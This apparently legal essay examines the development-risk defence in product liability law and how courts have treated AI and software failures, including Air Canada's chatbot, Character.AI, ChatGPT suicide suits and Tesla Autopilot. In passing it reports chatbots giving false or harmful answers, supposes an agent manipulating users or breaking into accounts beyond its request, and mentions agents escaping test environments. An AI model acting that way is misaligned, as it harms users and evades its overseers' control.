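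According to Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (2024), Germany's Medicines Act of 1976 made drug companies liable for development risks. The European Commission's first draft of a product liability directive, published the same year, would have extended this liability to every manufacturer. In 1979 the European Parliament proposed to exempt manufacturers that could prove the defect had been undetectable. The member states could not agree, so the 1985 Directive gave producers the defence in Article 7(e) and let each country exclude it under Article 15.

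Finland and Luxembourg excluded the development-risk defence for all products. Spain excluded it for medicines and food, and France for products taken from the human body, such as blood. Germany kept its separate rule for medicines.

Thalidomide's maker probably could not have used the defence. Rats show little sign of harm from the drug, but pregnant rabbits that take it have malformed young. A laboratory in the 1950s could have tested it on rabbits with the science of the time.

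### What the producer has to prove

Britain worded the defence differently in its Consumer Protection Act 1987. According to the legal guide Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025), the defence under the Act depends on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission took Britain to the European Court of Justice over this wording. It argued that the test under the Act was what a reasonable company in the industry would have found, which is close to negligence, while the test under the Directive was what anyone could have found.

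In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95), decided in 1997, the Court held that the standard is the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, including the most advanced, and not the producer's knowledge or the usual practice of its industry. Britain still won, because the Commission could not point to any British judgment that had applied the Act more generously, and the Court expected British judges to interpret the Act in line with the Directive. Chambers reports that courts read the defence narrowly.

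The Court added that the knowledge must have been accessible when the producer put the product into circulation. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a discovery in a Chinese-language journal that never leaves the region. A European producer would not have to know about it. But one scientist's warning in an international journal could defeat the defence, even if most experts disagreed. Izquierdo Grau thinks machine translation and AI have made it harder for producers to plead ignorance. If the Manchurian journal were online today, a producer could probably find and read the article in minutes.

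AI companies keep much of the relevant knowledge to themselves. An English judge later suggested that unpublished research inside one company's laboratory might be as inaccessible as the Manchurian article. If a developer privately learns that a training method produces agents that attack outsiders, it could not use the defence, but its rivals might still be able to until it publishes the finding.

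The producer also has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. The taxi company can't do this just by showing that its own testers found nothing, because a method it never tried might have exposed the defect.

After a crash, engineers can rebuild the scene in a simulator, run the same driving system and watch it fail. Anyone could have run that simulation beforehand, so in one sense the failure was discoverable, but only the crash showed which scene was worth simulating. If the system fails in one scene in a million, a company that tests 100,000 random scenes has about a 10% chance of finding a failure, and one that tests 5 million has more than a 99% chance. Article 7(e) does not mention the cost of testing. If courts accepted every reconstruction as proof that a defect was discoverable, the defence would hardly ever protect software. A fairer test would be whether any known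 search method would probably have found that failure, or a similar one, without hindsight.

### Infected blood and cracked bottles

Courts have disagreed about whether the defence covers a known danger that nobody can find in a particular unit. Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered such a case in 1995, after a reusable mineral-water bottle exploded and injured a nine-year-old. The bottler argued that no inspection could have found the tiny flaw in the glass. The court rejected the defence because everyone in the business knew that reused bottles sometimes have such flaws. In its view, the defence covers dangers in a product's design that nobody could recognise, not a known danger that inspection fails to find in a single bottle.

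In *Hartman v Sanquin* (1999), an Amsterdam court heard the claim of a patient who had caught HIV from a transfusion in 1996. The blood bank had tested the donation, but the donor had caught the virus too recently for the test to detect it. The court held that the blood was defective, because the public could expect blood to be free of HIV. It still accepted the development-risk defence, because there had been no practical way to detect the virus in that donation.

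Two years later, in *A v National Blood Authority*, the English judge Mr Justice Burton reached the opposite result. The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors had known for years that blood could transmit a form of hepatitis they couldn't identify, but they had no test for it during part of the period covered by the claims, and routine screening in Britain began only in September 1991. Burton held that the defence fails once a producer knows, or could know from accessible information, that its products may have the defect, even if it can't tell which ones do. From then on, it supplies them at its own risk. Later English judges have criticised his method of deciding whether a product is defective, which is a separate question from whether the defence applies.

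In both cases, the blood supplier could predict that some donations would be infected, but not which ones. Article 7(e) of the Directive gives the Dutch court some support, because it refers to the existence of "the defect", and one particular donation injured the patient. But the English reading fits strict liability better. A blood bank that knows one donation in a million carries a virus can expect some infections, put money aside for them and look for a better test. Under the Dutch reading, the patient who happens to receive the infected blood bears the whole loss.

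### Whether an unexpected learned behaviour is a development risk

The taxi company is in much the same position as the blood bank. It knows roughly how many people the successor will injure, but not which ones. On the English reading, that knowledge would probably rule out the defence.

The German bottle case helps the passenger less, because a flaw in the taxis' policy is a design flaw. But in 2009 the same court considered a design, after a car's side airbags went off when it hit potholes. It held that the defence depends on whether the general risk of failure that comes with the chosen design was undiscoverable, rather than the specific fault in the car. A manufacturer that chooses a neural network knows that the network may misread a scene.

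Some writers would exclude the defence for nearly all AI failures. According to Izquierdo Grau, most of the few authors who have considered the question think that AI products are inherently unpredictable, so producers have to accept unpredictability as a risk of selling them. Izquierdo Grau agrees, but also argues that a self-driving car is more predictable because it bases its decisions on data from the whole fleet. That argument is weak, because more data may reduce a policy's failures without making the remaining ones predictable.

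Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas expect the development-risk defence to "play a key role" in claims about automated vehicles, especially those with learning algorithms. Izquierdo Grau, who quotes them, replies that they confuse the defence with the question of whether the algorithm is defective, which a court has to decide first.

A developer can make a better argument by comparing AI with medicines. In 1957 everyone knew that a new drug might have unknown side effects. If such general knowledge defeated the defence, hardly any drug company could ever use it, and Article 7(e) would be pointless. The knowledge that learned policies sometimes do unexpected things is just as general, and it doesn't help anyone discover a defect.

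The fact that a policy can behave unexpectedly cannot be the defect either, because then every learned policy would be defective, including those that save lives. The defect has to be more specific, such as a tendency to mistake the side of a white lorry for open sky. If no method available at the time could have revealed that tendency, the developer seems to be the kind of producer the defence was meant to protect.

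It is also harder to say what the defect is in a learned policy than in a bottle. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026), the legal scholar Mindy Duffourc argues that AI products strain the usual test of defectiveness because they show "behavior", while traditional products have static conditions. A flaw in a bottle exists before the bottle explodes, and a good enough microscope could find it. A bad tendency in a neural network also exists beforehand, but it is spread across a huge number of weights and may show only in certain situations.

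As in negligence, much depends on how broadly the court describes the danger. For the taxi, "it may fail to stop for a stationary vehicle" seems about right. The description is narrow enough that engineers would know what to test, and the danger has long been familiar. The defence should therefore fail, even if nobody could have predicted that the car would mistake this lorry for sky.

Suppose a hospital's AI system learns to give two approved drugs at intervals that no doctor would have chosen. Patients recover faster, but years later some develop a nerve disease through a mechanism unknown to medicine. If no test available while the system was in use could have revealed the danger, its developer should be able to use the defence, just as a drug company could. The defence depends on the danger being new to science, so a new way of causing a familiar injury would not be enough.

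### How American courts changed their minds

American courts have mostly dealt with undiscoverable dangers in cases about missing warnings. In *Beshada v Johns-Manville* (1982), workers made ill by asbestos sued its manufacturers, who argued that nobody had known of the danger when they sold the asbestos. New Jersey's highest court rejected this defence. It reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost through their prices, and would do more safety research if they had to pay for dangers they failed to find. Scientific knowledge at any time depends partly on how much industry has spent on research. The court also doubted that juries could reliably decide what had been knowable decades earlier.

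The court largely retreated from *Beshada* two years later in *Feldman v Lederle Laboratories*, where an antibiotic had discoloured a young child's teeth. It confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances and held that a drug company has to warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about. But the company had to prove that the information had not been available. The court also held that a company that learns of a danger after it starts selling a drug must then warn of it.

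In *Brown v Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court considered DES, a prescription drug that women took to prevent miscarriage and that caused cancer in some of their daughters years later. The court refused to apply strict liability to the design of prescription drugs, and required warnings only about dangers that were known or scientifically knowable. It feared that companies would otherwise delay or abandon useful medicines. One of its examples was a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which had risen from 11 cents a dose in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, and $8 of that went into a reserve for insurance.

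The *Restatement* of 1997 also limits design claims to foreseeable risks, so an American claimant may have to prove that the danger was foreseeable. In Europe, the producer has to prove that nobody could have discovered it.

### The date of knowledge under the 2024 Directive

Article 11 of the new Directive keeps the defence but extends the period in which knowledge counts. Under the 1985 rules, a court considers what people could have discovered when the producer put the product into circulation. Under the new text, it also considers what they could have discovered while the product was within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates.

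Suppose the taxi company introduces the successor in January. In June, researchers publish a test that reveals its trouble with parked lorries, and in September one of the taxis injures the passenger. The company could rely on the state of knowledge in January under the old rules, but not under the new ones, because the test appeared while the company could still change the software. The defence might still succeed against a claim by someone injured in March.

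Article 11 refers to the time of release "or" the period of control, so a company might argue that it only needs to prove the defect was undiscoverable at one of them. But a recital refers only to the period of control, which suggests that the defect must have remained undiscoverable throughout. Article 11 also gives the company no time to react. If researchers published their test on Monday and the crash happened on Tuesday, no update could have been ready, but somebody could already have discovered the defect.

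The company may lose the defence after the first accident. Every taxi runs the same policy, so when one hits a parked lorry, the company has reason to examine them all. The defence can then protect it only against claims from people injured before anyone could have understood the problem.

Izquierdo Grau, who wrote about earlier drafts, concludes that a manufacturer can't use the development-risk defence while the product is within its control. The final text doesn't go that far. Article 11 does stop manufacturers that control their software from using the defence that a defect arose only after release. If a car learns unsafe behaviour on the road, such a manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the car drove well when new, but it can still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the behaviour.

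Izquierdo Grau similarly argues that it is hard to imagine a security flaw that manufacturers could not have found, because they can consult a European database of vulnerabilities and send out updates. The database lists only flaws that somebody has already found, so it can't show whether a new one was discoverable. But search methods are improving quickly, and if an AI model could have found the flaw in an afternoon, a manufacturer will struggle to prove that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed it.

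The Commission's 2022 proposal would have stopped countries from excluding the defence. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to let them do so, and Article 18 of the final text allows it in two ways. A country may keep an existing exclusion if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. It may also introduce a new one, but only for specific categories of products, for a reason of public interest, and no more broadly than necessary. It must notify the Commission of a new exclusion and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion.

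A government could perhaps use this power to exclude the defence for driverless taxis. "Products that contain AI" may be too broad to count as a specific category, since it would include some toothbrushes. Izquierdo Grau warned that a system like this could treat manufacturers of AI products unequally, because some countries would allow them the defence and others would not.

### Monitoring and correcting a product after release

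Because later discoveries count against it, a manufacturer has good reason to monitor its product after release. It may also be liable if the lack of a necessary safety update makes the product defective. The Directive does not require manufacturers to issue updates, but one that could have issued a necessary update can't defend itself by showing that the product was safe when it left the factory. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate risks throughout a system's life, including with data they gather after release. Izquierdo Grau points out that a product can meet every safety requirement and still be defective.

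Negligence law has required some of this for decades. In 1986, after a fatal accident on a Honda motorcycle fitted with another company's fairing, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a manufacturer's duty to monitor its products can extend to accessories that other companies make for them. The developer of an AI agent might likewise have to monitor how the agent behaves with other companies' tools.

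Section 10 of the American *Restatement* requires a seller to warn people after a sale if a reasonable seller would do so. The main considerations are whether:

- the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk
- it can identify the people who need the warning, who probably don't know of the risk
- the warning can reach them and they can act on it
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

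Such a warning was once expensive, because a manufacturer of lawnmowers, for example, might have had to trace thousands of buyers who had moved house. The developer of an online AI system can often message every user within an hour, so it can seldom argue that a warning would be too burdensome. It can also switch off a dangerous function or replace the policy, which is more like recalling a product than warning about it. Under section 11 of the *Restatement*, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has ordered a recall, or if the seller has started one and carries it out carelessly. This limit on liability is easier to justify for cars that must be towed to a garage than for software that the developer can replace by sending a file.

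Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes a growing focus in England and Wales on producers' responsibility after a product reaches the market, even without major legislation.

Monitoring also produces evidence that can defeat the defence, so a company might be tempted not to look. Rane described the same temptation in testing. But a company that doesn't look may still lose the defence. Suppose the taxi company's logs contain 40 near misses with parked lorries and nobody has read them. The passenger could ask the court to make the company disclose the logs, then argue that anyone who read them would have discovered the defect.

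### What the Law Commission proposes for England and Wales

Britain left the EU before the new Directive, so the 1987 Act still applies there. The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is reviewing the Act. It published a consultation paper on 8 October 2026, and people can respond until 14 January 2027. In *Product liability*, the Commission proposes keeping the existing defences but updating them so that they "continue to work effectively in cases concerning digital products". It expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027. In a 1977 report, the Commission recommended that producers should be liable for development risks, but Parliament included the defence in the 1987 Act.

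The important change would be to the date on which courts judge what was known. If they look only at the day of supply, a company could later learn of a danger, be able to fix every copy, and still use the defence because nobody knew of the danger on that day. The review's terms of reference, which the Law Commission published in December 2025, suggest that a "State of the Art" defence may need to change because producers can update software repeatedly.

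That name is confusing because the terms of reference use it for the rule that a product isn't defective just because a safer one comes later, while Freshfields uses it for the development-risk defence. The taxi company might need both. It would use the rule if the passenger compared the successor with a better system released a year later, and the defence if she argued that the successor itself had a flaw.

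Some of the Commission's other proposals would make the development-risk defence more important. Products would include AI systems, and courts could presume a defect where proof is exceptionally difficult, so more claimants would get far enough for the producer to need the defence. The proposals would also extend the absolute time limit for claims from ten years to 25 for latent harm. Dangers that nobody can discover at first often appear late. Many of the women whose mothers took DES were teenagers or older when doctors found their cancers, so a ten-year limit would have ended their claims before they knew they had any.

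### Innovation and the incentive to look for dangers

Supporters of the defence argue that companies would otherwise withhold useful products, and that insurers can't easily price a danger nobody has identified. The argument is strongest when the producer receives only a small share of its product's benefits. Suppose a diagnostic system would bring patients $100 million of benefits and earn its developer $10 million, but would probably cause $20 million of harm that nobody can yet discover. If the developer had to pay for the harm, it would expect to lose $10 million and would drop the product. Patients would then lose benefits worth five times the harm. The developer could try to raise its price instead, but hospitals might be unable to pay more.

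The defence can also discourage research into safety. Suppose $3 million of research has a one in five chance of producing a test that would prevent $50 million of injuries. On average the research prevents $10 million of injuries, so it is worth doing. But a developer that doesn't have to pay for injuries from undiscoverable dangers saves nothing by funding it. The research could cost the developer more if it reveals a danger that is hard to fix, because the developer can then no longer use the defence for that danger.

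The objective standard of knowledge solves only part of this problem, because it gives developers a reason to use every test that others have published but little reason to invent new ones. The companies that build the most capable AI models may be the only ones with enough access to invent those tests. The reasoning in *Beshada* therefore applies better to AI than to a product that any university can buy and test.

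There is little evidence from countries that exclude the defence. In a 2004 study for the European Commission, the Fondazione Rosselli concluded that the defence helped to preserve incentives to innovate and kept insurance costs fairly stable. Finland and Luxembourg have excluded it for decades, but they are small markets whose manufacturers sell much of what they make in countries that allow it, so an effect on innovation would be hard to detect even if one existed. The vaccine prices in *Brown* show that liability can be expensive, but they reflected the cost of lawsuits in general, not just lawsuits about undiscoverable dangers.

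German medicines law is a better test because the country's drug industry is large. The law has made drug companies liable for development risks since the 1970s. It now caps damages at a lump sum of €600,000 for each person and €120 million for each drug, and requires companies to have insurance or similar cover. Germany still has one of Europe's biggest pharmaceutical industries. Nobody knows which drugs companies gave up because of the rule, and the caps protect companies from the largest claims. But the German experience is evidence that companies can get cover for development risks when the law limits damages.

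Izquierdo Grau would keep the defence for medicines and food and thinks it will hardly ever apply to AI, which is almost the reverse of Spain's rule. A good reason to treat AI developers more strictly is that they have more power than drug companies to find unknown dangers and remove them. An AI developer chooses how to train its system, can collect records of what it does and can often correct every copy at once, whereas a drug company can't change how the human body works or alter pills that patients have already swallowed. That reason is weaker for the hospital's dosing system, because its developer lacked medical knowledge that better records of the software's decisions might not have supplied.

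## How courts have treated failures that nobody programmed

Companies have already had to answer in court for computer systems that did things the companies neither programmed nor expected. How much each decision proves depends on how far the case got. A judge who refuses to dismiss a claim decides only that the allegations would be enough to support it if proved. At summary judgment, the judge decides whether a jury could reasonably find for the claimant on the evidence. At trial, the judge or jury decides what happened. A settlement ends the case without a ruling on the claim, and the defendant usually pays without admitting fault.

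### Toyota's unexplained acceleration

In April 2009 Ida St. John, aged 83, crashed her 2005 Toyota Camry in Columbus, Georgia. She testified that the car sped up when she took her foot off the brake, and that braking did not stop it. Many other Toyota drivers told similar stories. Toyota said she might have pressed the wrong pedal. In 2011 a US government study with NASA engineers found no electronic cause.

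Her lawyers could not identify the fault. Their software expert, Michael Barr, wrote a report on a suspected "Full Throttle Bug", but the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California struck out the report in August 2013 in *St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc* (2013). Toyota argued that she had no case unless she could name a specific defect and show that it caused the crash.

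Judge James Selna disagreed that October. According to Midpage's summary of the ruling, *In re Toyota Motor Corp*, he held that Georgia law did not require her to pinpoint one defect when the evidence showed a malfunction and the car could not record such failures. This reasoning resembles the malfunction doctrine. He allowed her experts to testify about weaknesses in the software's design and about safer alternatives. Insurance Journal (2013) reported that he sent the design-defect and failure-to-warn claims to trial and dismissed the negligence and manufacturing-defect claims. The negligence claim failed because Georgia law did not allow a claim for negligent design, not because the failure was unforeseeable.

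The ruling left open whether the car had malfunctioned. Toyota began talks to settle the remaining federal cases two months later. Two state juries decided similar claims that October, with opposite results. In Los Angeles, according to Toyota (2013), a jury rejected a claim that a 2006 Camry was defective because it lacked a system that lets the brake override the accelerator. In Oklahoma, jurors saw skid marks, which the claimants' lawyer argued were evidence that the driver was braking. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), they also heard Barr and the engineer Philip Koopman describe software faults that could disable the car's safety mechanisms. The jury awarded $3 million to the driver and her dead passenger's family, and Toyota settled before jurors could decide on punitive damages.

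Judge Selna's reasoning would help someone injured by a neural network, since engineers often can't say which part of the network failed. But people wrote Toyota's software line by line, so if it was at fault, the cause was probably an ordinary programming mistake that nobody had found.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2020, concerned deals that two programs had made before anyone at either company knew about them. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it. On 13 April 2017 its staff changed some passwords but forgot to update its trading program to match, which left the program unable to fetch prices from other exchanges. The program normally did about 98% of the market-making on the exchange, so offers to buy and sell began to run out.

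Six days later, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ethereum might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price available. The best offers left came from B2C2, whose director, Maxime Boonen, had written its trading program. The program needed a price even when the market was empty, so he had entered a fallback of 10 bitcoin for each unit of Ethereum, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for Ethereum worth about 12. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

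Quoine relied on the law of mistake, under which a party may be unable to enforce a contract if it knew the other side was mistaken about the terms. Quoine argued that Boonen knew, or should have known, that nobody would pay such a price except by mistake.

Four of the five judges rejected this defence. They held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. In case that was wrong, they also considered whose knowledge would matter. B2C2's program was deterministic and could do only what its programmer, Boonen, had written it to do, so they looked at what he knew from when he wrote it until the trades took place. He did not have to foresee the exact mistake, because "programmers are not expected to be prophets". It would have been enough if he had known that only a mistaken trader would accept his price and had set out to profit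 from that. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to protect B2C2 from unexpected events and had not thought through how such a trade might happen.

B2C2 therefore won its contract claim, although the court reversed a separate finding that Quoine had broken a trust.

Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a person in Boonen's position would have thought on learning what had happened. The answer was clear from the subject line of Boonen's email the next morning, "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance thought people who trade through computers don't agree to be bound by an obvious malfunction. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. He would have let the court undo the trades, since no innocent third party had yet bought the bitcoin.

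The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer that might be said to have "a mind of its own". The majority's distinction between deterministic programs and others won't settle such cases, because a trained neural network can be deterministic even though no programmer chose what it does in each situation. If training produced a trading policy that makes absurd offers because they are sometimes profitable, a court could not ask why somebody had entered the price, since nobody would have chosen it.

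A court could still use the majority's rule that knowledge gained later counts. An overseer who saw in the records that the policy was profiting from other people's errors, and left it running to exploit them, would have the relevant knowledge. Mance's test would be simpler to apply because it doesn't depend on there being a programmer.

### Chatbots that gave false information

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the journey. Moffatt bought tickets, travelled and then applied, but Air Canada refused the reduction.

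In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

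The decision doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it is unclear whether an employee wrote the wrong answer or a model generated it.

OpenAI won summary judgment in *Walters v OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in Georgia. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, had embezzled money. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, soon worked out that the accusation was false and never published it. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the accusation as fact.

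Walters also failed to show that OpenAI had been careless. The company had worked to reduce such errors and had told users about them. The court rejected his argument because it would have made OpenAI negligent simply for operating a system that can make mistakes.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to excusing an unpredictable failure. But OpenAI won partly because this kind of failure was predictable and it had warned the person who received the false statement, not because it claimed to be surprised. A warning would help a developer less if its agent made something up and acted on it before anyone could check.

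### Injury claims against chatbot companies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, its founders and Google. She alleged that the company had designed the characters to seem human, let children use them without proper age checks and failed to warn of the dangers.

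In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, the defendants mainly argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech and that the app was a service, not a product. Neither argument depended on the chatbot being unpredictable. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She held that the app was a product as far as the claims concerned defects in its design, but not as far as they concerned ideas or expressions in the conversations. She was not prepared to decide at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

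Those two kinds of claim may be hard to separate when a model has learned its behaviour. A missing age check is clearly part of the design. But if a developer trains a chatbot to keep people talking, and it learns to make them feel guilty for leaving, the harmful words are expression but also result from what the developer chose to reward. No higher court reviewed Judge Conway's distinction, because the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026.

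Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20 similar suits pending against OpenAI in June 2026. Stan also reports that courts have rejected chatbot companies' attempts to use Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Those rulings remove one obstacle to the claims but leave open whether a chatbot was defective or caused an injury.

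In one of these suits, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI had rushed the model's release. In its court filing responding to the suit, OpenAI blamed "unforeseeable use", among other things, and pointed out that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed Raine to seek help. The company had publicly acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Because that statement came after Raine's death, his parents would need evidence that OpenAI knew of the weakness earlier, or should have known.

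Another suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

This is the company's argument, not a ruling, and the part about duty is stronger than the part about what OpenAI could have known. What it could have known depends on what the gunman typed and what the company's monitoring could detect, which a court can't decide without evidence. Even if OpenAI could not foresee this plan, it could foresee that some users would discuss violent ones. On duty, American courts are reluctant to hold a business liable for a customer's deliberate crime. But the claimant can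 reply that she alleges the product itself encouraged the attack, not only that a warning was missing.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. In its complaint, the state calls ChatGPT dangerous and blames it for users' suicides and for playing a part in mass shootings. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Five weeks later, Uthmeier asked an appeal court to throw out a large verdict against Tesla, arguing that such awards deter innovation.

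### Benavides v Tesla

That verdict concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

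Tesla blamed McGee, who had taken his eyes off the road and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The claimants replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it could not handle and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, a summary of an earlier ruling, describes a 2016 video in which Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage.

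In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and 67% on McGee, who had already settled. It valued the claimants' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal.

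Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The company's position is that McGee alone was to blame and the car was not defective. Business groups supporting it set out a fuller argument in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The claimants had argued that the car should have had three more features:

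- a limit on where drivers could switch on Autopilot
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

The business groups reply that few cars had these features in 2019, so buyers would not have expected them. They add that the claimants identified no car that would have prevented the crash, and point out that Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the manufacturer made it. They also argue that braking for obstacles outside the lane would make cars stop for imaginary dangers, and other cars might hit them from behind.

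The last argument is serious, because every such system has to trade missed hazards against false alarms. The argument from industry practice is weaker. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a car with both a driver-monitoring camera and a limit on where its system would work. That same year, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended both kinds of safeguard to Tesla and other carmakers after an earlier fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla still has a reasonable argument about causation, since McGee might have reached for his phone in any car. The claimants answer that he reached for it because he trusted Autopilot to stop.

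The claimants' lawyer, Adam Boumel, argues that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla put it on the road "before it was ready and before it was safe". Judge Bloom's ruling also favours the claimants. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, she had earlier sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the claimants did not exist.

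Tesla's supporters may have a better chance with the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, argues that Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, while the claimants relied only on strict liability, which needs no proof of carelessness. It cites *Tesla v Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeal court refused to allow punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash. If the court kept some punitive damages, the foundation would limit them to the amount of the compensation, reducing the total to about $85 million. Florida, Alabama and Georgia suggest, as a fallback, limiting them to three times the compensation, for a total of about $170 million.

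None of these arguments depends on Autopilot doing something unexpected. Tesla knew the system could not handle every road and warned drivers to stay alert. The jury had to decide whether that warning was enough.

### Other claims about driver assistance

Tesla has settled many of the other Autopilot suits. One was over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Tesla hit a fire engine parked across his lane in California in February 2023. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that the company settled with his family in September 2026. The terms are confidential. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), adds that in May 2025 the judge had dismissed a claim that Tesla concealed the dangers, but let the family argue that its marketing, through the name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's public statements,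 had misled drivers.

Claimants can fail if they can't explain what was wrong with the design. In *Jauregui v PACCAR*, a case about a death involving a truck's driver-assistance system, the claimant objected to the design targets of no more than one false alert per 1,000 miles and one needless braking per 5,000. A system tuned this way may miss more real hazards. The Ninth Circuit (2026), a federal appeal court for the western United States, found that she had not explained why the targets were unreasonable, shown that they departed from industry or regulatory norms, or proposed a reasonable alternative. The court did not publish the decision as a precedent, but it shows how hard it is to challenge a performance target without evidence of a better one.

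### Who acts when an agent acts

In August 2026, the same court considered a different problem in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon complained that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a district court ordered Perplexity in March to stop while the case continued. The district court thought Amazon would probably win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, because Amazon had not authorised the access even if its customers had.

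The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses certain computers without authorisation, so the Ninth Circuit asked who had accessed Amazon's. Perplexity's assistant takes pictures of what is in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that those servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court held that the assistant, however advanced, is a tool and not a person, and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon. It therefore cancelled the order against Perplexity.

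McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the decision is narrow. It concerns a temporary order, the meaning of "access" in the hacking law and a similar California statute, and the facts before the court at the time. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that a provider might still become the responsible party if it does more to direct the agent, though nobody knows how much more.

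The assistant in this case did what its users asked. The reasoning is harder to apply to an agent that breaks into an account when its user only asked it to compare prices. The user did not intend that, and the developer may not have either. According to Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker asked at the oral hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" If the agent is only a tool, it can't have the intent the statute requires, so perhaps nobody has committed the offence. Techdirt's *Negligence stories* reports that most commentators reached a similar conclusion about the agents that escaped from test environments in 2026, partly because no human had decided to break in.

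An injured person may still have a claim in negligence, which doesn't require intent. The developer could be liable for giving the agent too much access or monitoring it too little, even if nobody meant the agent to enter the account.

### Whether unpredictability has excused anyone

No court in these cases freed a company from liability just because its system had acted unpredictably. Air Canada came closest to making that argument, and lost. But when the law requires knowledge or intent, a company can benefit from not having known what its system would do. B2C2 kept its contracts partly because Boonen had not known that only a mistaken trader would accept his price. The same reasoning could protect a developer from a hacking charge or punitive damages. It is much less useful against a claim for ordinary compensation, which may require only carelessness or a defect.

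The cases also contain few emergent failures, which arise from a system's training or interactions without anyone intending them.

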